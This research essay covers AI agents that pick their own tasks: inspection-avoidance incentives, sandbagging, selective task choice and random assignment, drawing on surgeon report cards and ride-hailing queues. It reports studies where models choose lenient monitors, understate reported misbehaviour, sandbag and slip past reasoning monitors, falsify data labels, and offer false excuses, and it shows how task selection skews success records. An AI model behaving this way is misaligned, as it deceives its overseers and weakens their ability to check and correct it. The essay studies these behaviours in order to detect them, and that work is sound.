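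A principal can also decide whether to inspect after seeing the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment by Saig and colleagues on a service that could answer with a cheap language model or an expensive one, and the client couldn't see which it used. Under the best contract, the client paid $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. If the answer was short, the client had it compared with a reference and paid $0.47 if it compared favorably. This left the client 14% better off than the closest contract without a second check. An agent choosing tasks under such a rule can't tell beforehand which ones will escape inspection. The rule becomes less reliable if the agent can adjust the length of its answers to suit the rule.

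### What avoiding inspection reveals

In the same example, an agent willing to cut corners values an uninspected task 2 more than one that inspectors check half the time. It gains 2 by cutting corners on the uninspected task. Cutting corners on the other would bring 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 on average, so it does that task properly and gains nothing extra. An honest agent does both tasks properly and has no reason to prefer either, unless inspection itself leaves it worse off.

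Inspection often burdens even an honest agent, which may have to wait for a reviewer or spend tokens answering comments. Suppose each inspection lowers the agent's payoff by 1, or by 0.5 on average for a task that is inspected half the time. The honest agent then prefers an uninspected task too, but a bonus of just over 0.5 is enough to make it choose the inspected one. The corner-cutter needs more than 2.5, because it also gives up the 2 it would have saved by cutting corners. If the principal offers two versions of a task and a bonus of 1 for the inspected one, only the honest agent takes the inspected version.

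The size of the bonus an agent turns down to avoid inspection is therefore more informative than the avoidance alone. Still, turning down a large bonus doesn't prove dishonesty. An honest but weak agent might fail 30% of inspections and lose 10 each time, which adds an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5. It would want a bonus of 2, not far below the corner-cutter's 2.5. The principal can tell them apart by checking some work that each agent believes nobody will inspect. The weak agent's work should be about as good as usual, while the corner-cutter's should be worse.

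Avoiding inspected work suggests that an agent takes shortcuts, but accepting it is weaker evidence that the agent doesn't. An agent that can get its shortcuts past the inspector has no reason to avoid inspection. An agent that suspects the choice itself is a test may also take the inspected version, accepting a small loss now to avoid closer checks later. Comparing how often agents choose the inspected and uninspected versions works best when they choose often, the stakes look ordinary and nobody announces how the choices will be used.

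### Evidence on monitored work

There seems to be no published experiment in which AI agents choose between tasks that differ only in how closely someone will check them. Laboratory games about inspection usually vary something else. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), for example, has human participants play an employee who decides over 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee has only one job and chooses how hard to work at it.

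Wang and colleagues' method would need little change to fill this gap. An experimenter could offer a model two copies of the same task, say that a reviewer will read one of them, and vary the bonus for picking the reviewed copy. So far, the evidence covers only related choices.

The closest evidence comes from how models choose between monitors. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open models a way to report their own misbehavior, such as adopting an answer suggested by a misleading hint. When reporting was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases in which a separate judge found misbehavior. When the instructions required or rewarded using the reporting tools, most models strongly favored an AI monitor over a human one. When the options were an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human, they mostly chose the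 AI or the junior human, and almost never the lead.

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models pick the monitor they expect to be most lenient. The models' stated reasons were that an AI monitor was more efficient and that the matter was minor. Golchin and Wetter reject this explanation because the descriptions of the monitors didn't mention efficiency, but they didn't mention leniency either. A junior reviewer is probably less strict, but interrupting one is probably also less disruptive, so the results fit both explanations. The models did consistently play down what they reported, labelling as minor 474 of the 478 reported cases that the judge rated as medium or high in severity. Whatever its cause, a habit of choosing junior reviewers would matter if agents choosing tasks from a list could also choose who checks their work.

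Other studies test whether models behave differently when they believe someone is watching. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* explains the reasoning behind one such test. If a model deletes important messages less often when it learns that people are monitoring it, its decisions probably depend on whether people would notice. If the rate stays the same, monitoring probably has little effect.

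*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated situations, such as an email assistant deciding whether to pass on a message. The researchers varied 12 features independently, including a hint that a person would review the model's actions. In one situation, for example, the user says she will check the emails when the model has finished. The hint had small and inconsistent effects. Giving the model a goal or a conflict with its users increased unsanctioned behavior in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect. However, the researchers adjusted the situations until some models misbehaved, and some models wrote that they thought they were in a test, so the results may not carry over to ordinary work.

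Simply telling models that they are being observed can have even less effect. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models that had received a hint mentioned it in their reasoning in 20.7% of trials. When they were told that someone was observing their reasoning, the rate was 21.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Models follow incentives more reliably when the payoffs are explicit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested what models chose to disclose under different audit rules. When models saw the expected payoff of each option, they almost always followed the incentive, whether it favored honesty or omission. They did so much less reliably when they had to work out the best choice from a description of the rule. An agent may therefore ignore a line saying that someone might review a task, yet respond strongly to a list that states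 the chance of inspection and the penalty. Repeated training could have a similar effect, because it teaches an agent which choices score well even if the agent never calculates why.

Experiments can also test how much reward a model will give up to avoid oversight. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In one version, picking 3 also brought more human oversight, at an intensity from 0 to 10. Other versions replaced oversight with outcomes such as reduced computing power, shutdown or, as a reward for picking 2, free time. A model averse to oversight should give up the extra point once the intensity passed some level. Across eight models and six outcomes, only 5 of the 48 combinations showed a coherent trade-off of this kind, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. These figures combine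 all six outcomes, so they can't show how models respond to oversight in particular. They do suggest that a principal would need to observe many repeated choices, with bonuses of several sizes, before concluding much from an agent's apparent aversion to inspection.

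## Sandbagging and selective task choice

An agent that wants to avoid a task, or to hide how well it could do it, can pass over the task or take it and sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. Researchers have studied sandbagging far more than task choice, mainly because sandbagging could undermine tests for dangerous abilities.

An agent can hide a capability or avoid work it dislikes either by sandbagging or by choosing other tasks. A model can hide its knowledge of chemistry by answering questions wrongly or by never claiming a chemistry task. An agent that dislikes writing documentation can write it carelessly or leave it to others. Selective choice takes less skill, because an agent can pass over a task after reading its title, whereas a sandbagger has to know roughly what a good answer looks like to fall short of it believably.

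A test of dangerous abilities normally gives the model every question, so a model can deliberately score low only by answering wrongly or refusing. When agents choose tasks from a shared list, a model could hide the same abilities by skipping the tasks that would reveal them, without giving any wrong answers.

A score well below chance can reveal sandbagging. On a test of 100 questions with two options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 50 right by guessing and has only a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer. A person who scores 35 almost certainly knew many of the answers and avoided them. Neuropsychologists have long used this principle to detect feigned impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that it worked less well on small language models. When told to underperform, the models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

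Unclaimed tasks give no such clue. They leave only a pattern of choices, which a weak agent or an honest specialist could also produce.

### Whether models work less hard for causes they dislike

Models have consistent preferences when they choose between tasks, but they might still work equally hard on any task they are given. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether they do by changing who would benefit from the work.

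In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models from two companies choose between every pair of 72 entities that could receive donations, then ranked the entities by each model's choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to, and repeated the question up to 100 times if a model refused. All five models took more attempts to answer when the question involved entities they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

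The models' preferences had a much weaker effect on the quality of their work. The models answered yes/no questions about short passages for a user who would donate any winnings to a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the entity, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear pattern. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. Slama and colleagues also tried 53 research tasks and 16 hacking challenges that required the models to use tools. They found no significant differences, but they ran too few trials to detect a small effect.

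These results suggest that dislike affects whether a model does a task more than how well it does it, since refusing to answer is closer to passing over a task than to doing it badly. The link with refusals was less consistent on the reading questions. One model refused more often for entities it disliked, another refused more often for entities it liked, and two never refused. The models' stated reasons weren't always reliable. The model that refused more for disliked entities was also more likely to object that answering would be cheating in those cases.

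*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) looked for quality differences that a right-or-wrong score might miss. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, each model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the outcomes.

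| What changed in the prompt | Entry whose win rate is shown | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model liked or disliked | Liked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to work hard, or none | Appeal to work hard | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit from a preferred outcome. An appeal to work hard produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28, so the models had room to improve and the judges could tell when they did. Larger differences in preference didn't produce a benefit, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays.

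Harmful outcomes lowered quality, especially in grant abstracts, where the entry for the harmful cause won only 29.9% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals, so some models accepted the work and did it worse. They say this looks like sandbagging. But they picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the drop could be a milder form of trained refusal. An agent might also do worse work on a legitimate task that looks harmful, and its principal would receive a weak result instead of an objection.

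Neither experiment made the work itself unpleasant. A model that avoids long lists of temperature conversions, as many of Wang and colleagues' models did, might also do them less carefully when it has to, but these results can't show whether it does.

### Giving up sooner

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that models' preferences affected their effort. They asked three models to send a small amount of Bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. In separate conversations, the models rated how much they would like a donation to each recipient. The correlation between these ratings and the number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Betley and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and it used fewer than twenty recipients.

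The conflict with the other two experiments is probably smaller than it looks. A model writing an essay produces one text and stops, but a model whose payment keeps failing has to decide after every error whether to try again, so its preferences have more chances to affect the result. Persistence is therefore more like choosing or refusing a task than like writing well. Some recipients, such as political parties, were also controversial, so part of the effect could be the same aversion to harm that Zhou and Ackerman found.

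Small differences in persistence can matter when success takes several attempts. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.2, and after each failure an agent gives up with probability 1/5 if it likes the task and 1/3 if it doesn't. The agent eventually succeeds 56% of the time if it likes the task and 43% if it doesn't, even though each attempt has the same chance of success in both cases. The agentic tasks that Slama and colleagues used could have shown such a difference, but only if it was large enough to detect in their small sample.

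The act of choosing may itself also increase persistence. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried hardest when they could pick the recipient, harder even than when experimenters assigned them the recipients they tended to pick. GPT-5.5 didn't show this effect. If the effect carries over to ordinary work, a principal who assigns every task may get less effort from its agents as well as less specialisation.

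### The search for unprompted sandbagging

Models can sandbag when told to. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models could do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while performing normally elsewhere. It is much less clear whether models sandbag unprompted in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said in 2025 that there was no evidence yet of spontaneous attempts. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no instances.

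OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two relevant outside tests. The AI Security Institute found no cases where Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted, and very few where it refused to help. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs.

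The GPT-5.6 Sol result shows that a model can deliberately do bad work, in this case by falsifying labels, at a high rate without being told to. Astra's low rate is harder to interpret. Apollo found that in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

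In OpenAI's own tests, researchers told Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They also told it to avoid detection, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had failed on purpose. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate failures. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none for either model, even when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

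These tests measure what Astra can do on request, but Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. Williams is expressing a concern rather than reporting a measured result.

### Catching a sandbagger

Sandbagging means performing below one's ability, and it is hard to detect partly because the tester may not know what that ability is (*Propensities Please*, 2026). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest in which a red team knew the models' abilities and a blue team did not. The red team trained five models, some of which performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could use the password to confirm the hidden ability. The blue team, without the password, had to identify which models were sandbagging.

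The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and flagging all three honest models as sandbaggers. The red team had trained the honest models to behave oddly in harmless ways, such as using double negatives, and the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so that their mistakes looked like those of a model that couldn't do better.

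The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. Training on other kinds of task, where the model wasn't sandbagging, didn't reveal the hidden ability. But training on the demonstration also improved some honest models, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team's final score was two out of five.

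Restoring performance may be enough for developers, who mainly need to know what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend training models for this purpose but warn that models with a built-in password may be easier to fix than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

These methods for detecting sandbagging all start from a model that has attempted the task. If an agent has skipped every chemistry task, evaluators have no low score to explain and no reason to suspect that a demonstration would raise it, so someone has to give the agent a chemistry task first.

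### Agents that hide why they want a task

Agents that divide work among themselves often have to explain their choices, and an explanation could reveal a motive that the task list doesn't. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests how far such explanations can be trusted. In its simulated company, employees' personal AI agents divide the work. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, must take one task each, and one of the two tasks requires working with an engineer named Bob. Private messages show that both women refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment, although both are better prepared for the task with him.

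Each agent had instructions to staff the work and not to reveal anything its employee had shared privately. Another agent kept asking what the real obstacle was. Alice's agent couldn't easily get her the other task, be honest, and keep her secret all at once.

Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the task with Bob, and 107 of those misled their colleagues. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was very well prepared for the other task. The other 66 said only true things but presented a minor consideration as their actual reason. Most of the remaining 28 declined to explain. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, usually because neither agent would give way.

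Forbidding agents to disclose their real reason made false reasons more common. Without any instruction about confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed that they wanted to avoid Bob, and 38% deceived nobody. With a strict confidentiality instruction, only 1% revealed it, but the share that deceived nobody fell to 21%. Telling agents never to lie didn't reduce false claims, which 30 of 100 agents made with that instruction, compared with 28 without it.

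The agents' private reasoning often didn't settle the matter either. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, but 18 of those then talked themselves out of the objection. Betley and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Claude Opus 4.6 how many spots all living giraffes have. The user had promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was answering honestly. An agent could talk itself into a low estimate of its chances on a disliked task in the same way, and then decline the task for what looks like a good reason.

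A follow-up experiment by Taraz and colleagues offers a better check than asking the agent. Alice objected to Bob, and a colleague invited her to a meeting at the only time Bob was free. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as Alice's agent, cited this meeting as a fixed commitment in eight of ten runs. In a control version where Alice had no objection to Bob, the agent usually asked to move the meeting. Experimenters can therefore expose an excuse by removing the suspected motive and seeing whether the obstacle disappears, at least where they control the motive.

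These experiments show that agents can defend a choice of task with plausible but misleading reasons that nobody told them to invent. The preference was the user's, however, and protecting Alice from Bob is a legitimate aim. The results also come from one scenario built to create a conflict, so they don't show that agents conceal dislikes of their own.

### How task choice distorts success rates

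A principal who can't trust explanations may look at results instead. But selection changes those too. Suppose a pool contains 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and an agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. On the whole pool, it would succeed 72.5% of the time. If it takes 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, it can expect

(45 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.5) / 50 = 90.5%.

The agent's record is 18 percentage points better than its performance on the whole pool, although it tried its best on every task and reported every result truthfully.

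Now suppose a second agent is better at both kinds of work, succeeding on 97% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. It takes the 5 easy and 45 hard tasks the first agent left, and succeeds on 72.7% of them. On the full pool, it would have succeeded 83.5% of the time, 11 points more than the first agent. A principal who compares their records would see the second agent as 18 points worse, and might replace the better agent.

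An agent could also use selection to look weak. If the first agent took the 5 easy and 45 hard tasks itself, it would succeed only 54.5% of the time. It wouldn't have to fail anything on purpose, so a search for deliberate mistakes would find none. An agent that never took a hard task would leave the principal with no evidence about its ability on hard tasks.

### Assigning some tasks at random

The principal can get an unbiased estimate by drawing some tasks at random and assigning them before any agent chooses. If the pool has N tasks and the agent's chance of success on task i is pᵢ, each task is equally likely to come up, so the expected success rate on a drawn task is

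(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

The expected success rate on randomly assigned tasks is the agent's average over the whole pool, 72.5% in the example. The principal doesn't need to know which tasks are hard, because easy and hard tasks come up in proportion to their numbers. Any one sample will still differ from the average by chance. The typical size of this difference, called the standard error, is about 10 percentage points with 20 assigned tasks. With 80 it is about 5, so a gap of 18 points would stand out.

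The sample of assigned tasks must be drawn before the agents choose, because the tasks they leave behind would be mostly hard. Any tasks an agent returns must also be recorded. Suppose an agent receives 10 easy and 10 hard tasks and returns 8 of the hard ones. Its expected success rate on the 12 it keeps is 87.5%, which again reflects its choice of tasks. Counting returned tasks as failures gives 52.5%, which correctly measures how often an assignment led to a finished task but understates what the agent could do.

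An agent also shouldn't make the random draw itself. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends, and the models favored the activities they liked. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between liking an activity and picking it was about 0.8, though the model usually presented its choice as random. The bias disappeared when the models could use a coin-flip tool. A tool that gave only the current time didn't remove the bias for most models, even though they could have used it to choose randomly. With the time, a model still has to decide which readings stand for which option.

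The result of the draw also has to be binding. In the staffing experiment by Taraz and colleagues, agents sometimes proposed a coin flip to decide who would work with Bob, and the others usually refused on procedural grounds. The coin was flipped in only two runs, and in one of them the losing agent kept its claim to the other task.

Random assignment lowers the success rate when agents specialise well. In the earlier example, two agents with opposite strengths succeeded on 90% of the tasks they chose and would have succeeded on 65% of tasks assigned at random. Assigning a tenth of their work at random would lower their success rate from 90% to 87.5%.

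A gap in performance between chosen and assigned tasks doesn't prove cherry-picking. In the same example, both specialists do 25 points better on the tasks they choose, and the principal benefits from their choices. To tell cherry-picking from specialisation, the principal should assign random tasks to several agents and check whether the others do better on the kinds of task that one agent doesn't choose.

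An agent can still deliberately underperform on randomly assigned tasks. Suppose the agent from the first example lowers its success rate on assigned hard tasks from 50% to 20%. Its measured average falls to 57.5%, which is an unbiased estimate of its performance on assigned work but understates its ability by 15 percentage points. A principal who trusted the figure might stop giving it hard tasks, so an agent that disliked them would have a reason to underperform.

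A sandbagging agent has to leave behind bad work, which the principal can examine. The principal can also draw two random groups of tasks and tell the agent that only one group will count as a measure of its ability. If the agent does worse on that group by more than chance would explain, its effort depends on how it expects others to use the result. An agent that did equally badly on both groups would pass this check. The principal could then train it on a correct demonstration and look for a jump in performance, but Taylor and colleagues' blue team saw such jumps in honest models too.

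## How surgeons and ride-hailing drivers picked easy work, and what reduced it

New York and Pennsylvania publish how many patients die after bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. They adjust the figures for how ill the patients were, because a health department can't assign patients to surgeons at random to find out who operates best. New York released figures for hospitals in December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992. Pennsylvania released both in November 1992.

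Pennsylvania's reports rate each surgeon who did at least 30 bypass operations as having more deaths than expected, fewer, or about as many, according to *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*. *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences?* (Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues, 2010) found that poorly rated surgeons in the state, and those without a rating, did fewer operations. Most bypass operations aren't emergencies, so a surgeon who worries about losing work to a bad rating can turn a patient down.

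### Scoring surgeons fairly

Risk adjustment means scoring a result relative to how hard the case was. New York records whether each patient has any of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure or an earlier heart attack. A statistical formula turns these into a predicted chance of dying in hospital. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, then calculate

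risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / predicted deaths) × statewide death rate.

Suppose the statewide death rate is 2.5%. Surgeon A does 200 routine operations, for which the formula predicts 2 deaths, and 2 patients die. Surgeon B does 200 operations on sicker patients, for which it predicts 8 deaths, and 6 die. B's raw death rate is 3%, three times A's 1%. After adjustment, A scores 2/2 × 2.5% = 2.5% and B scores 6/8 × 2.5% ≈ 1.9%, so B has the lower adjusted rate.

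New York published risk-adjusted rates from the start, but surgeons could still gain by choosing their patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains that this is mainly because surgeons know things about a patient that the state's records leave out. Suppose the formula gives every patient with diabetes a 4% risk, which is right on average. A surgeon can see that half of them have a mild case and a 2% risk, and half have a severe case and a 6% risk. A surgeon who takes both kinds in equal numbers scores 2.5%. One who takes only the mild cases scores 2/4 × 2.5% = 1.25%, and one who takes only the severe cases scores 3.75%, though all three are equally skilled.

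Weaker surgeons have another reason to avoid the sickest patients. They may do almost as well as the best surgeons on routine operations, so a record of only routine operations doesn't show the difference in skill.

Luck can also deter surgeons from operating on high-risk patients. Suppose an average surgeon has had 2 deaths, as predicted, and is considering a patient with a 20% risk. If the patient dies, the surgeon's score rises from 2.5% to 3/2.2 × 2.5% ≈ 3.4%. If the patient lives, it falls to about 2.3%. The expected score is still 2.5%, but a cautious surgeon may not want a one-in-five chance of a much worse public record. A patient with a 1% risk leaves the score almost unchanged 99 times in 100.

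### What happened to the patients

Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records of patients aged 65 and over from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, and used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year as a measure of how ill the patient was. As a check, they also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, since hospitals can't easily select patients in an emergency.

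| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart-attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart-attack patients became more expensive at about the same pace everywhere. Bypass patients became clearly healthier in the two states that published scores, but not in the other states as a whole. In three neighbouring states (Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey), bypass patients' previous spending fell by only 1.6%. After controlling for other differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimate that the scores lowered the level of previous illness among bypass patients by about 4% to 5%.

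The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, but the whole increase went to healthier patients, who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients got less angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon. Their rate fell by about 1.5 to 1.7 points, from a base of 8.8%.

The scores raised readmissions for heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points more among sicker patients than among healthier ones, and second heart attacks by about 0.5 points more. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Deaths among sicker patients rose by about 0.8 points assuming the scores took effect in both states in 1993, but did not rise significantly assuming New York's took effect in 1991. Hospital costs also rose.

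Meanwhile, the death rate of patients who did have a bypass fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute this apparent improvement in surgery to healthier patients. An agent that takes 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones improves its record in the same way.

Some of the sorting was useful specialisation. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues use as a stand-in for high quality, were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were much healthier than before. Sick patients have the most to gain from a good surgeon, so this sorting probably helped them. The benefit didn't make up for the harm in the period studied, which was at most the first four years of the scores. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might improve or leave the field.

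Which patients a state counted also seems to have mattered. California and Wisconsin published death rates for everyone with a given illness, rather than everyone who had a given operation. A hospital can't improve that kind of score by refusing to operate, because the patient counts either way. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection in these two states, though they had expected little effect anyway because the scores used less detailed data. The equivalent for a shared task list would be to score a team on every task, including the ones nobody claimed.

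### Studies that disagree

Other researchers found little harm in New York. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3% between 1987 and 1992. If surgeons had been turning many patients away, that share should have risen. Deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide, even though New York's patients were arriving with more risk factors.

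That last point contradicts Dranove and colleagues' explanation for the falling death rate. But Peterson and colleagues' data stop in 1992, the year New York began to name surgeons, and don't cover Pennsylvania. Average access can also improve while access for the sickest patients worsens, as Dranove and colleagues' figures show.

Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. A hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or 10% of its volume, after the state first flagged it for high mortality. Nearly all were low-risk patients, and the number of high-risk patients didn't fall. If flagged hospitals had been refusing the sickest patients, they should have lost mostly high-risk ones. Healthier patients or their doctors were probably choosing other hospitals.

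The flagged hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate also fell by 1.2 percentage points in the following year, from an average of 3.8%. Part of that drop could be a return to normal after bad luck, because a hospital is more likely to be flagged after an unusually bad period. Cutler and colleagues compare New York's hospitals only with each other, so they can't detect selection that happened at every hospital at once.

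A study by Glance and colleagues found that New York's better surgeons operated on high-risk patients. But Healthcare Economist's *Are High-Quality Cardiac Surgeons Less Likely to Operate on High-Risk Patients* (2007) points out that some surgeons may have recorded their patients as riskier than they were. Overstating risk improves a surgeon's score even if the surgeon turns no patients away. An agent that helps estimate the difficulty of its own tasks could likewise improve its score by overstating it.

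Surgeons say that the scores affect whom they treat. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey in which 63% of cardiac surgeons reported accepting only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the scores. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes another survey, in which 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less willing to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state published results for bypass surgery but not for surgery on torn aortas. This comes close to meeting the test for strategic cherry-picking, but the operations also differ in that a patient with a torn aorta usually has few alternatives to surgery.

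Selection against the sickest patients therefore seems real, at least in the early years, but its overall size and cost are uncertain.

### Leaving the riskiest cases out of the score

New York also scored angioplasty results, and in 2006 it stopped counting patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can't pump enough blood. Doctors had reportedly been avoiding these patients. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes McCabe and colleagues' study of heart-attack patients in shock. After the change, these patients became 28% more likely to get angioplasty in New York, compared with 9% in four other states. Their risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and by 9% in the other states.

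The result depends on what New York is compared with. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) matched patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan, which had no public scores. New York's angioplasty rate rose from 31.1% to 40.7%, but Michigan's rose from 41.2% to 57.8%. Since the rate rose in Michigan too, the new rule may have had little to do with New York's increase. In both studies, New York's rate stayed lower than elsewhere.

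Treating shock patients may never have hurt doctors' scores much. Healio (2017) reports an analysis of New York's data in which including these patients made no significant difference to the risk-adjusted death rates of hospitals or doctors. If so, doctors were avoiding a mostly imaginary penalty, and a better formula would have helped only if they trusted it.

The drawback of excluding hard cases is that the score no longer measures how well anyone handles them. An AI agent could take on an unscored hard task without risk, but it could also neglect the task without lowering its score.

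### Job-training centres that were paid for placements

A US federal job-training programme set up in 1982 paid local centres according to how many trainees found work and how much they earned. Critics expected centres to enrol people who would have found jobs anyway, a practice economists call cream skimming.

Suppose one applicant has an 80% chance of finding work with training and 75% without, while another has a 45% chance with training and 30% without. Training the first adds more to the centre's score, but training helps the second more, raising their chance by 15 percentage points rather than 5. If applicants were usually like this, paying centres for placements would encourage them to train the people who benefit less.

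*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that cream skimming had little effect on efficiency. Heckman and colleagues later wrote that, if anything, it may have brought a small gain. Employment soon after training didn't predict how much the training helped in the long run, so choosing people by their job prospects was often no worse than choosing them another way. At one centre with records on everyone who applied over two years, case workers even preferred the least employable applicants.

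The detailed evidence comes from an experiment at 16 of more than 600 centres. A broader review, *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), concludes that performance systems did lead to cream skimming and other strategic responses. Both findings can be true, because cream skimming may be common and still do little harm, unless the people left out would have gained the most, as the sickest heart surgery patients probably would have.

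### Why drivers refuse short trips

An airport queue for ride-hailing drivers is almost the reverse of Claude Code's ordered task list, because companies such as Uber and Lyft order the drivers instead of the tasks and let them refuse rides. When a passenger requests a ride, the app offers it to the driver who has waited longest, then to the next if that driver refuses, and so on.

*Randomized FIFO Mechanisms* (Castro, Ma and colleagues, 2021) explains why a first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue leads drivers to cherry-pick. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, a short trip pays $10 to $20 on average and a long one can pay $60. A driver at the head of the queue who refuses a short trip gets another offer within seconds, so the driver loses very little by refusing. If each refusal takes ten seconds, a passenger refused by twelve drivers has waited two minutes and may well cancel. The trip then never reaches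 drivers further back who might gladly have taken it.

One of their examples shows how far back such a driver may be. Every minute, riders request one trip worth $75 to the driver, six worth $25 and three worth $15. Eight drivers arrive each minute, and each could earn $20 an hour elsewhere, so a minute of waiting costs 33 cents. A driver will give up a $25 trip for a $75 one if the extra wait is less than

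(75 − 25) / (1/3) = 150 minutes.

One $75 trip comes up each minute, so the first 150 drivers in the queue all refuse the $25 trips. The app completes only one trip a minute instead of eight. The drivers don't benefit either, because more of them join the queue until the wait for a $75 trip reaches 225 minutes, which costs $75 in lost time.

### Offering trips at random

Now suppose the app offers each trip to a random driver anywhere in the queue, which holds 360 drivers in this example. A driver gets a $75 offer about once in 360 minutes and a $25 offer about once in 60. Waiting for either takes 51 minutes on average and costs about $17, and the trip is worth about $32 on average. Random offers work because this long wait leaves a driver who refuses a trip with an expected $15, so a $25 trip is now worth taking at once and a $15 trip is a toss-up.

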